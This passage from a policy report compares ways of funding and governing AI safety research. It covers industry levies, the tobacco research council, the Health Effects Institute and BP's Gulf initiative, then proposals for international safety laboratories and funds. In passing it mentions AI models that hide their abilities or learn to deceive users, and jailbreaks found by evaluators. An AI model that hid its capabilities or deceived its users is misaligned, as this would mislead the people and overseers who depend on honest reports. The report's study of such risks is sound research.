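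A much less encouraging earlier study, published by Scott Wallsten in 2000, found that companies cut their own research spending by about a dollar for every dollar they received from SBIR, which would mean the grants produced no additional research. The two studies measured different things, so they can both be right. A company with plenty of money can use a grant to replace what it would have spent anyway, while a company with none can't. For a safety fund, this is a reason to prefer university groups and small non-profits over companies that already have large research budgets.

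Even Howell's result doesn't show that the set-aside as a whole is worthwhile. A set-aside adds nothing to the total research budget, so giving money to small companies leaves less for universities and other recipients. Howell compared companies that won grants with companies that narrowly missed them, and didn't estimate what a university laboratory would have discovered with the same money.

The programme also depends on Congress renewing it. Its legal authority expired on 30 September 2025 while members argued about reforms, and the lapse froze billions of dollars across the agencies. President Trump signed a renewal on 13 April 2026, and both programmes now run until 30 September 2031. The renewed law allows awards of up to $30 million for companies that can match the sum with private capital or other government money. Matching makes it harder to fund a project that has no other backers,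 which is sensible for a product but may be the wrong test for safety research with no commercial value.

### How far the cases resemble AI

| Scheme | Base and rate | Who collects and who spends | Was the money paid? | Was the research additional? | What did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gambling, voluntary | No fixed base or rate | Recipients that operators chose | Yes, but very unevenly | Partly, as it was the sector's only funding | It paid for a national support network |
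| British gambling, levy | 0.1–1.1% of the previous year's yield for most operators | The Gambling Commission collects, and UKRI spends most of the research share | Yes, just under £120 million in the first year | Partly, because it replaced earlier gifts | Too early to tell |
| Italian drug promotion | 5% of promotional spending | AIFA collects and spends | Yes, but AIFA's calls for proposals were irregular | Often, especially for trials that compared treatments | Some firm clinical answers and at least one change in care |
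| Genome ethics | At first 3%, later at least 5%, of the genome institute's budget, now of its extramural part | The institute reserves and spends it | Yes | Mostly, with some displacement of other bioethics | A new academic field, with uncertain influence on policy |
| US small business | 3.2% of extramural research budgets, plus 0.45% at the largest agencies | Each agency reserves and spends its own share | Mostly, with repeated shortfalls | Yes for companies short of money, doubtful for others | More venture capital, patents and revenue |

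The fields these schemes covered each resemble the AI industry in some respects, but none was one where a few companies controlled the object of study, employed most of the experts and owned most of the equipment.

The British gambling industry is the best guide to collecting money from companies. Gambling operators, like AI developers, have strong commercial reasons to avoid paying, and their contributions vary greatly when payment is voluntary. Even a low-rate levy on AI developers would matter. If Anthropic paid 1.1% of the compute and infrastructure spending in its latest published quarterly figures, it would contribute about $61 million for that quarter. The industry's AI Safety Fund started with just over $10 million in total.

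But a gambling company needs a licence, and the regulator that collects the levy can act against a company that refuses to pay. Most countries don't require a licence to train an AI model. Because there are so few large AI developers, each would also have more bargaining power than a typical bookmaker. If three companies supplied nearly all of a fund's income, the fund would face a large shortfall if one of them had a bad year or moved abroad.

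The Italian case is the closest match to independent researchers studying a powerful company's product. The doctors who ran the trials worked in hospitals and research institutes, and they could usually get the drugs they wanted to test. Even so, about €1.3 million of the money lost on abandoned studies went to trials that stopped because the drug or the placebo was unavailable. With closed AI models, independent researchers would normally lack access, so a levy on AI companies would need to come with a duty to provide it.

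The Italian timetable would also be too slow for AI. If a team signed a contract today and published after the median 74 months, its paper would appear in early 2033, long after the developer had retired the model it studied. Some of that delay comes from recruiting patients with rare diseases, which AI researchers don't have to do. But the 515 days between approval and the start of work point to administrative delays, which could hold up AI safety grants just as easily.

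The genome programme most resembles a safety budget inside an AI company, because the same institution paid for the science and for the people who examined its consequences, and one director had authority over both. OpenAI's Superalignment team was in a similar position, except that no law protected its share. The genome programme's survival suggests that a legal floor, recalculated every year, can protect a research budget from unsympathetic management, but what happened to the working group suggests that it can't protect the people who want to act on the research. Ethics scholars also had a large advantage over AI safety researchers, since they could do most of their work with a salary and a library, whereas interpretability researchers need the model and the processors.

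The small-business programme is the least similar in purpose, but it is the most useful for anyone drafting a pledge based on research budgets. AI companies could reclassify spending as federal agencies can, and they don't have to publish their budgets in comparable detail. If agencies miss a legally required 2.5% target even when congressional auditors check their spending, a company's unaudited claim to have met a 20% target is weak evidence that it did.

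Displacing other research could do less harm in AI than in other fields. When a US agency reserves money for small companies, it may displace good university research, which is a loss to the public. When an AI company moves researchers and compute from capability work to safety, the company and its customers lose the capability research, but people who think AI is advancing too fast would count some of that loss as a benefit. That benefit depends on the company actually taking the resources from capability research. A company that raises extra money for safety and keeps expanding its capability teams can meet its quota without slowing down.

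## Who controls research that industry pays for

When Britain introduced its gambling levy, gambling companies lost the right to choose which research they paid for. Most companies that fund research keep at least some of that choice, and an AI developer that spends its safety budget in-house keeps all of it. A company with enough control over the questions, researchers, data and publications can get convenient results even from honest scientists.

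### Shaping results without faking them

The simplest way for industry to control the research it pays for is to choose the questions. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes how Fabbri and colleagues sorted research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% concerned physical inactivity as a cause of ill health, and only 10% concerned highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies are sound, readers will learn very little from them about the sponsors' products.

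A sponsor can also choose an easy comparison. The same article cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can show doctors that a drug works, but not whether a competitor's drug works better.

Industry influence is harder to detect when a company exerts it by choosing which researchers to fund. If ten scientists honestly disagree about a product's dangers and the company funds only the three who doubt the dangers, those three can hire more staff and publish more papers than the others. The European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring, publishing and criticising research is expensive, so companies are more likely than public health groups to do it on a large scale.

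Outsiders cannot check the analysis when the sponsor controls the data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials, of which 364 (89%) favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92% when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the cost. Only five trials had data available to others, while the rest offered either no access or some other route to it.

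Finally, a company can decline to publish results. Suppose a useless drug has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a trial by luck, and the company runs twenty trials. On average one will succeed, and if the company publishes only that one, readers will see a well-run trial that suggests the drug works. A laboratory that runs twenty safety tests on an AI model and publishes only the reassuring ones would mislead people in the same way.

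### The size of the sponsorship effect

The best evidence on how much the source of funding matters comes from medicine, where most trial reports name their funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

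Cochrane's main measure is a risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. The ratio for favourable results on whether the product works was 1.27. If 60% of other studies favoured a product, about 76% of sponsored studies would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
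| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

Cochrane graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could plausibly make favourable findings much rarer or much more common.

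Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding from patients or researchers who is receiving which treatment), so poor technique doesn't explain the difference. The bias probably comes from things those checks don't cover, such as the choice of question or comparison.

The difference may also have an innocent explanation, which is that companies only pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, while independent researchers take on the doubtful ones. Cochrane's comparison can't rule this out, because funders weren't assigned to studies at random. But this choice of drugs wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results.

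The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The industry-sponsored studies found smaller benefits, although 18 of 19 drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. One plausible reason for the smaller benefits is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs accurate results. AI developers also have good reasons to want accurate tests of their own models, but they face a temptation to draw favourable conclusions when they present the results to customers or regulators.

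### The tobacco industry's research council

By the early 1950s, researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. On 4 January 1954, the big American tobacco companies replied with the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They described people's health as their basic responsibility and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They said a respected scientist would run it, with advice from a board of scientists who had no stake in the cigarette business. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

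The idea owed a lot to John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the companies' chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it. They could then give more prominence to sceptics and keep a controversy going. The committee also hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a similar foundation in the sugar industry. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the industry created it in 1943 to fund research supporting its position.

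The council spent roughly $300 million over four decades. Much of it paid for respectable biomedical research by well-known scientists, but a lot of that work was on the basic biology of disease and had little bearing on whether cigarettes were killing people. The companies could cite the total as proof that they were looking for the answer, and say that more research was needed.

The advisory board didn't control all of the spending. The council also ran "special projects", which closely involved the industry's lawyers and helped supply evidence and witnesses for lawsuits. In proposed findings for a racketeering case against the companies, the US Department of Justice (2003) alleged that the companies often funded the same scientist through several sources, and that they kept funding special projects after they stopped running them through the council.

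The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the companies had "falsely denied, distorted and minimized" the dangers of smoking for decades, although they had recognised the growing evidence in internal documents before 1964. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, the appeals court upheld part of her decision and vacated part. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

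The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between the tobacco companies and most American states had already dissolved the council, along with two other industry bodies. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* adds that Kessler's ruling banned the companies from recreating any of them.

All this came out only through lawsuits and leaks. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* examined an industry-funded study of second-hand smoke, and could trace the companies' influence only because millions of pages of their documents had become public. It recommends that journals require authors to disclose what a sponsor did during the research and writing, as well as what it paid. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements didn't work, but promoted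 them anyway to head off binding rules and improve their access to governments.

### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry founded the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study what vehicle emissions do to people. The EPA sets emission limits and the companies have to meet them, so neither side would have trusted research funded by the other alone. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the funding from the two sides as typically balanced.

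The sponsors help to identify research needs for the institute's five-year plans. After that, independent experts take over. A federal grant record on HigherGov, a site that republishes government data, sets out the steps:

1. The institute invites proposals on the topics in its plan, and outside scientists assess them.
2. A research committee selects the studies and oversees them.
3. The board of directors checks the selection process and gives final approval.
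4. When a study ends, a separate review committee examines it and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
5. The institute publishes the study and the commentary together.

The scientists who chose a study therefore don't make the final judgment of its quality. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists no post at the EPA or a vehicle maker for any of the institute's directors.

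The institute's best-known test came from the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 the study reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one when it set new air-pollution standards in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the results and wanted the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

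The institute arranged for a separate team to examine the data privately. The team first checked samples of the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates. It then repeated the calculation and got 28% instead of 26%. It also tried other statistical methods and tested other possible explanations, such as differences in income and climate. The link between pollution and deaths held up, although it was stronger among less educated people. The institute published the reanalysis in 2000. The opposite result would have been more convenient for some of its sponsors, which is good evidence of the institute's independence.

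This reanalysis is also an encouraging precedent for structured access to AI models, because outsiders checked a disputed result in depth without anyone having to publish the confidential material behind it.

In the year to June 2025 the institute received $13.25 million, including $7.36 million from the EPA and $5.25 million from industry. But $5.14 million of the EPA's money was for a separate energy programme. EPA grants for the main air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year. In September 2025 the EPA awarded another $15 million over five years, an average of $3 million a year. If most of the industry money goes to the main programme, companies now pay well over half of its costs, which weakens the balance that made the institute credible.

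Public money comes with its own interests too. The grant record lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the award's funding goals.

### BP and the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Within weeks BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research into the spill's effects. *From Disaster to Understanding* describes BP's plan as voluntary. While BP worked out the details, it made fast-track grants to start data collection, including $10 million to the Florida Institute of Oceanography, according to BP (2010). BP then signed a contract with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a non-profit that represents the five Gulf states, to create the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI).

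The annotated contract from GoMRI (2015) sets out what BP gave up and what it kept. A research board of twenty scientists ran the programme. BP and the Alliance each appointed ten, and could remove their own appointees at any time without giving a reason. BP employees and political appointees couldn't serve. If the board didn't reach consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of the members, or 14 votes on a full board. BP's ten appointees could therefore block a decision, but they needed at least four of the Alliance's to pass one.

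The board alone selected projects, using peer review, and did not have to consult BP. Each research group also had to certify that BP had not suggested any part of its project. But BP could veto changes to the research themes, and it had to approve each call for proposals before the board published it. A company with those powers can still exclude unwelcome questions from the research.

The universities owned their data and had to put it in a public database. They could publish without BP's permission unless they had used its confidential information. In that case, BP had 60 days to review the draft and could require them to delete the confidential parts. If BP didn't reply in time, the universities could publish.

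BP paid in quarterly instalments, so it held most of the $500 million for years. It could stop paying if the board judged the research inadequate, if projects departed from the call for proposals or if someone misused the money. The Alliance would then have 90 days to resolve the problem to BP's satisfaction. BP apparently never used this power, since GoMRI accounts for the full sum, including $413.1 million for research and $50.8 million for administration.

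An endowment gives a payer much less power over the research, because once the money is paid, the payer can no longer threaten to stop funding it. In separate criminal cases over the spill, the companies had to provide another $500 million, which became a 30-year endowment at the US National Academies, according to the Academies' *Who We Are*.

### Which rules made the difference

| | Tobacco council | Health Effects Institute | Gulf initiative |
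|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the board? | Tobacco companies chose the advisers | Independent directors, with no listed posts at the main sponsors | BP and the Alliance each appointed half |
| Who selects projects? | The advisers chose ordinary grants, but lawyers helped to run special projects | A research committee, with the board's approval | The board alone |
| Can the payer withdraw? | Yes | Yes, but the institute has two main sources of money | Only on listed grounds |
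| Who controls data and publication? | Most grantees could publish, but lawyers had a say in special projects | The institute publishes every study with a review | Universities own the data and must publish |

Having eminent scientists on the board isn't enough, because the tobacco council had them too. Its board could protect the quality of the grants it awarded, but had no power over projects that bypassed it. In the Gulf, by contrast, BP couldn't direct any of the initiative's money to a project the board had rejected. The rule against bypassing the board therefore seems at least as important as the rule about who appoints it.

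The power to withdraw money distinguishes the three bodies less clearly, because all of them depended on companies that could stop paying under some conditions. A second funder helps because the organisation may survive if one leaves. A contract that limits the reasons for leaving also helps. Data ownership lets other people find mistakes in the research, though it doesn't stop a funder from choosing convenient questions.

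Three cases are too few to show which rule matters most, and the payers had different motives. Honest research on smoking threatened the tobacco companies' entire business, whereas nobody doubted that the oil had come from BP's well. BP may have accepted an independent board partly because it had less left to hide. An AI company that feared its main product was unsafe would be closer to the tobacco companies' position.

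### Applying the rules to AI safety research

A safety team inside an AI company fails all four tests. Managers appoint its leaders, approve its projects and set its budget, and the company owns the data and decides what to publish. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked under these conditions and did not get the compute it sought. Such a team's findings can still be correct, and companies sometimes publish unflattering figures, as Anthropic did with its 6%, but outsiders can't tell what a company has left out.

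Companies can reply that their own researchers know the systems best. This is a strong point, since insiders have the weights, the training data and the logs, and can ask the company's engineers why a model behaves oddly. An outside team might spend months rediscovering what the company already knows. Cochrane's finding that sponsored trials were technically at least as good as the others is consistent with this.

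But expertise doesn't remove the incentive to present results favourably. Tobacco companies were also experts on their product, and Kessler found that they told the public something different from what they knew. Insiders should do much of the research, and people whom the company can't fire should be able to check it.

Outside researchers are more independent, but even if someone else funds them, a company that dislikes their findings can let their access to its model expire. The Gulf researchers rarely had this problem because BP didn't own the Gulf, so they could collect their own samples by boat.

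Copying BP's publication rule wouldn't work well either. BP could review only papers that used its confidential information. That exception was narrow for studies of marshes and fish, but a closed AI model's weights, activations and training data are all confidential. The same clause would let the AI company review nearly every serious study of the model's internals and delete whatever it could call proprietary.

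A better contract would list what the company may remove, such as model weights or details that would help an attacker, and send disputes to someone outside the company. It would guarantee access for the length of the project and allow the company to withdraw it only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. It should also keep BP's useful default of treating a company that doesn't respond as having consented.

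The Health Effects Institute is a sensible model for using insiders' knowledge without giving them control of the research. AI companies could tell an independent committee what worries them about their models, and the committee could choose the studies and publish the results. Cost needn't be an obstacle, since the institute's income last year was only slightly more than the AI Safety Fund had when it started.

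## Proposals for an international safety research organisation

The Health Effects Institute earned trust by taking money from two sides that doubted each other's research and letting neither run the studies. Governments also distrust each other's claims about AI, and an accident or attack that starts in one country could harm people in many others. Scientists have therefore proposed several international AI safety bodies. These proposals vary widely, and most of the bodies that exist, or that people called for in 2026, do or would do little research of their own.

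### Five kinds of body

The proposals take five forms, which differ in what the organisation owns and what it does:

- A joint laboratory owns compute, employs researchers and does the research itself.
- A joint grant fund owns only money, and pays researchers who work elsewhere.
- A network of national institutes helps government testers agree on methods, while each institute keeps its own staff and budget.
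- An assessment body reviews existing research and reports to governments on what it adds up to, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science.
- A standards body writes rules for developers, and in some versions checks that they comply.

Only the laboratory and the grant fund exist mainly to produce new safety research; the others depend on research done elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment, but warns that research on the risks of advanced AI is relatively scarce. This shortage would also limit a standards body, because it can't sensibly require developers to prove that a model is safe while nobody knows how.

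### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, outlined a joint laboratory called the AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER. It would have a lot of compute, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that make them. Leading experts would work there on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. Unlike CERN and ITER, it would not need to belong to governments, since so much of the expertise is in companies and non-profits.

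Ho and colleagues prefer one large project to spreading the same money across separate university groups, because people who work together share information faster and because a famous, well-equipped laboratory might attract researchers who wouldn't otherwise work on safety. The second reason matters more for additionality, because a laboratory that only gathers existing safety researchers gives them better equipment but adds nobody to the field.

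The same paper describes three other institutions. One would assess evidence, another would set standards, and the third, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it. Ho and colleagues expect that the Collaborative would do safety research anyway, and that with more money it could easily become a leading safety laboratory.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" gives the Safety Project only lukewarm support. It rates whether each function would help ensure safe development, giving "yes" to building consensus and setting standards but only "maybe" to safety research. It also leaves open whether a joint laboratory is the best way to make technical progress on safety, because the laboratory might not get the models it needs and might take experts away from AI companies. Both doubts are reasonable, although some of its authors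 worked for companies whose models the laboratory would have to borrow.

### CERN for AI

The phrase "CERN for AI" is older than this proposal and originally had little to do with safety. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call to Gary Marcus, who wanted an international collaboration as large as CERN to fund ambitious basic research and share the results globally. Two groups of European researchers published rival plans for laboratory networks in open letters. Part of the motive was that Europe was good at large scientific collaborations but had been less successful in AI.

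People now use the phrase for at least four different projects, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes by aim. The laboratory could supply compute to any large AI project, train frontier models for broadly shared benefit, apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or study how to understand and control AI systems.

The frontier and safety versions of the proposed organisation differ greatly. A laboratory that trains frontier models has to keep up with the richest companies every year to stay at the frontier. It also has to protect its weights from spies and criminals and decide who may use them, but it can study its own frontier models without a company's permission. A safety laboratory can be much smaller because it can study models that others have trained, but it then depends on those developers for access.

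A frontier laboratory could also make AI more dangerous by adding another competitor to the race. Its researchers might take more care than a company does because they would have no shareholders, but governments that had spent billions on the laboratory would also want to see impressive models.

### The Venice funds

In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met for three days in Venice to discuss how to enforce the limits on AI development proposed at an earlier meeting in Beijing. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and the Tsinghua University professor Xue Lan among the participants.

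IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. These would pay for basic safety research and for verification methods, which check a developer's claims without revealing its secrets. Suppose a Chinese company announces that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. American officials don't believe it, but the company won't hand over the weights. A good verification method would let the officials confirm that the company had run a particular test on that same model and got the result it reported. Later, governments might use similar methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs, with the help of auditors, software logs or mechanisms built into the chips.

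The participants wanted the funds to grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures", but didn't give a number. Even one per cent of what Anthropic alone was spending on compute and infrastructure in mid-2026 would be about $220 million a year, roughly 22 times the initial size of the industry's AI Safety Fund.

The statement is inconsistent about who should pay. One passage proposes that governments and philanthropists fund the research to keep it independent, but another includes corporations among the funders. Company money needn't spoil the research if the companies have no say over the grants. BP, for example, had no say over which projects its money funded in the Gulf of Mexico. The statement contains no such rule.

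IDAIS also asked for an international body to bring national safety authorities together. At first, it would make sure states adopted basic measures such as registering advanced models. Over time, it could set standards and help enforce them, for instance by having countries close their markets to developers that don't comply. The funds, rather than this body, would do the research.

### What pooled money can buy

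CERN, ITER and the International Space Station all needed equipment that no university, and not every country, could afford alone. Supporters of a joint AI laboratory make the same argument about compute, which looked easier to fund in 2023. Ho and colleagues illustrated the cost of staying at the frontier with a news report about Anthropic's four-year, $5 billion plan to compete with OpenAI. By mid-2026, Anthropic was spending more than that on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

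CERN's member states contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) a year. Anthropic spends $5.56 billion a quarter, so a frontier laboratory would need about fifteen times CERN's budget to match this one company for a year. Governments could find that much money in a war or a pandemic, but people usually have a smaller sum in mind when they mention CERN.

The comparison is much more favourable for a safety laboratory. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July. If research used half of all its compute, and that week was typical, safety work was using roughly $670 million of compute a year. An international laboratory with CERN's budget could slightly exceed that by spending half its budget on compute. However, the 6% is a strict count, so Anthropic's safety work may actually use more compute than the laboratory could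 buy. Ten governments sharing the laboratory's budget equally would each pay $150 million a year.

The funders of an international safety research organisation would have to keep paying for new hardware, because AI processors go out of date within a few years, whereas a particle collider stays useful for decades.

The laboratory could train its own models if it accepted being behind the frontier. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a model that cost $1 billion to train might cost $100 million two years later. But the laboratory can download for free an open model that trails the frontier by only a few months. Training its own would make sense mainly for experiments that depend on controlling the training. For example, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, leave one type of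 data out of the second, and see whether only the first learns to deceive its users.

### Sharing results with rivals

A joint laboratory or fund spreads the cost of safety research among the countries that benefit. Rival states also have a selfish reason to share their findings. If American researchers discover how to tell when a model is hiding its abilities, and a Chinese laboratory uses the method to catch a dangerous model before release, Americans are safer too. IDAIS therefore asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities.

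In practice, safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, since a method that exposes hidden abilities might also help engineers improve a model. Even companies in the same country find it hard to cooperate. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

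A joint body could decide what to publish one finding at a time. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a rule of this kind that Canada's AI safety institute has proposed for evaluators. They would publish the purpose and method of a test, but withhold test questions about weapons or hacking and the details of successful jailbreaks. This should work fairly well for evaluation, where the method and the dangerous details are usually separate. It is less useful when a single idea makes a model both safer and more capable, because publishing the safety improvement would also reveal the capability improvement.

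Verification looks like the best subject for rivals to study together. A check on a rival's model is useless unless both sides trust it, so both need to know how it works, and learning this doesn't make anyone's models more capable. It might, however, show someone who wants to cheat where the weak points are. The Venice participants wanted international teams to stress-test the methods, which is the sensible way to find those weak points early.

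### Researchers and models

A joint laboratory has to hire from a small pool of people, many of whom already do safety research inside AI companies. Ho and colleagues worried that this research may be best done close to the systems being studied, and that companies need their own safety experts. Company safety teams can be small enough that losing a few people would hurt them. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people, so a laboratory that hired five would have taken a fifth of the team.

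Then again, that team couldn't get the compute it needed. If a company wouldn't let its researchers work properly, it loses little when they leave, and they might achieve far more elsewhere.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a public body can compete with companies for technical staff. It has recruited more than 100, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its page on *The Alignment Project*. It did this despite paying less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, so that researchers can join the proposed laboratory without leaving their companies. This would help the laboratory and the companies share knowledge, but a researcher still paid by a company would be a poor choice to lead an investigation of that company's model.

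Access to models is the harder problem. Researchers who work with a company's best model might copy the weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or learn enough about its design to build something similar. Companies therefore have reason to refuse, and a leak could also spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues respond that the laboratory could divide up sensitive information, control how people use the models and limit membership. They add that interpretability researchers may not need the weights of the newest model. This last point is less convincing when the research is about the newest model itself, since Chlenski and colleagues' experiment suggests that findings from one model can be misleading about another.

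AISI's experience is the best available evidence of how this would work. Its testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. It has also needed the American government's goodwill. The Trump administration blocked US laboratories from giving AISI early access to their models until 11 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

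A treaty could give an international laboratory a right of access that AISI lacks. This is a strong reason to include governments as members, since philanthropists can supply money but can't compel a company to do anything. But the treaty would be worth little without the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

If the laboratory could not get access to closed models, it could still do plenty of research on open ones. But its independence from the closed companies would then depend on other companies continuing to publish their weights, which makes an international laboratory an odd replacement for open release.

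### Who may join

Nearly all the answers to the security objections involve excluding some participants. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership to protect the companies' models and to stop dangerous technology from spreading. Yet they also want broad membership in the long run, so that people around the world accept the research and use it. They would begin with governments and companies that already take the risks seriously, such as the US and UK governments, and attract others later. For example, the organisation could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states, while publishing the safety findings for everyone.

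China's membership is the difficult question. A laboratory without China would be easier to secure and more likely to win support from the US Congress, but it would have no influence over the developers of many of the strongest open models, which nobody can recall after release.

Countries with few AI companies have a different complaint, that others will decide which risks get studied. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African country in the international network of safety institutes, and proposes a continent-wide institute to ensure that research reflects African conditions. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili, and a laboratory with members only in rich countries might be slow to test for this.

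A grant fund holds no secret models, so it can accept applications from anywhere and publish the work it funds more easily than a laboratory can. It might be sensible to combine an open fund that has many members with a much smaller group of researchers who have access to closed models. People outside the smaller group would have to take some of its findings on trust, though good verification methods could reduce that need.

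### What exists now

The largest existing collaboration is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China isn't a member. The UK became coordinator when the name changed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

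The network's new name describes its work better than the old one did. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. This guidance is useful because two institutes that test the same model with different settings can easily get different scores, but it isn't research into how to make the model safe.

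American officials also have narrower aims for the network than its original name suggested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) represents the United States, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits it with founding the network. NIST, its parent agency, says the purpose of taking part is to promote practices that support innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also says that the centre, now called CAISSI, has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the centre had no head, was publishing no reports and was moving closer to the White House. Critics feared that it would soften its warnings to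 suit the technology industry. The network can't do much if the country with most of the leading companies loses interest.

Other countries are still setting up AI safety institutes. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set one up, although Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) found in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that its scope was still unsettled.

#### The Alignment Project

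The closest thing to the Venice funds is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the launch. The project's backers now include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, several philanthropies, and Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 grants and a total of £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average is £450,000 per project.

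AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which shows that researchers want to do this work. It shortlisted 101 and funded about 7% of all applications. The recipients work in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Judging by the projects AISI highlighted, a grant fund can support some safety research without access to closed models. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. A Stanford group is testing a training method whose results are easier to predict. Neither project needs a company's permission, because the economists work largely with theory and the Stanford group can train its own models. Such a fund is much less help to researchers who want to study the internals of a closed model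 such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Alignment Project also shows that joint funding can be fragile. In February AISI promised to open a second round that summer. By August it described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely" on its website, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had planned around the second round would have had reason to feel let down. Italian doctors had the same problem with their medicines agency's irregular calls.

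#### LawZero

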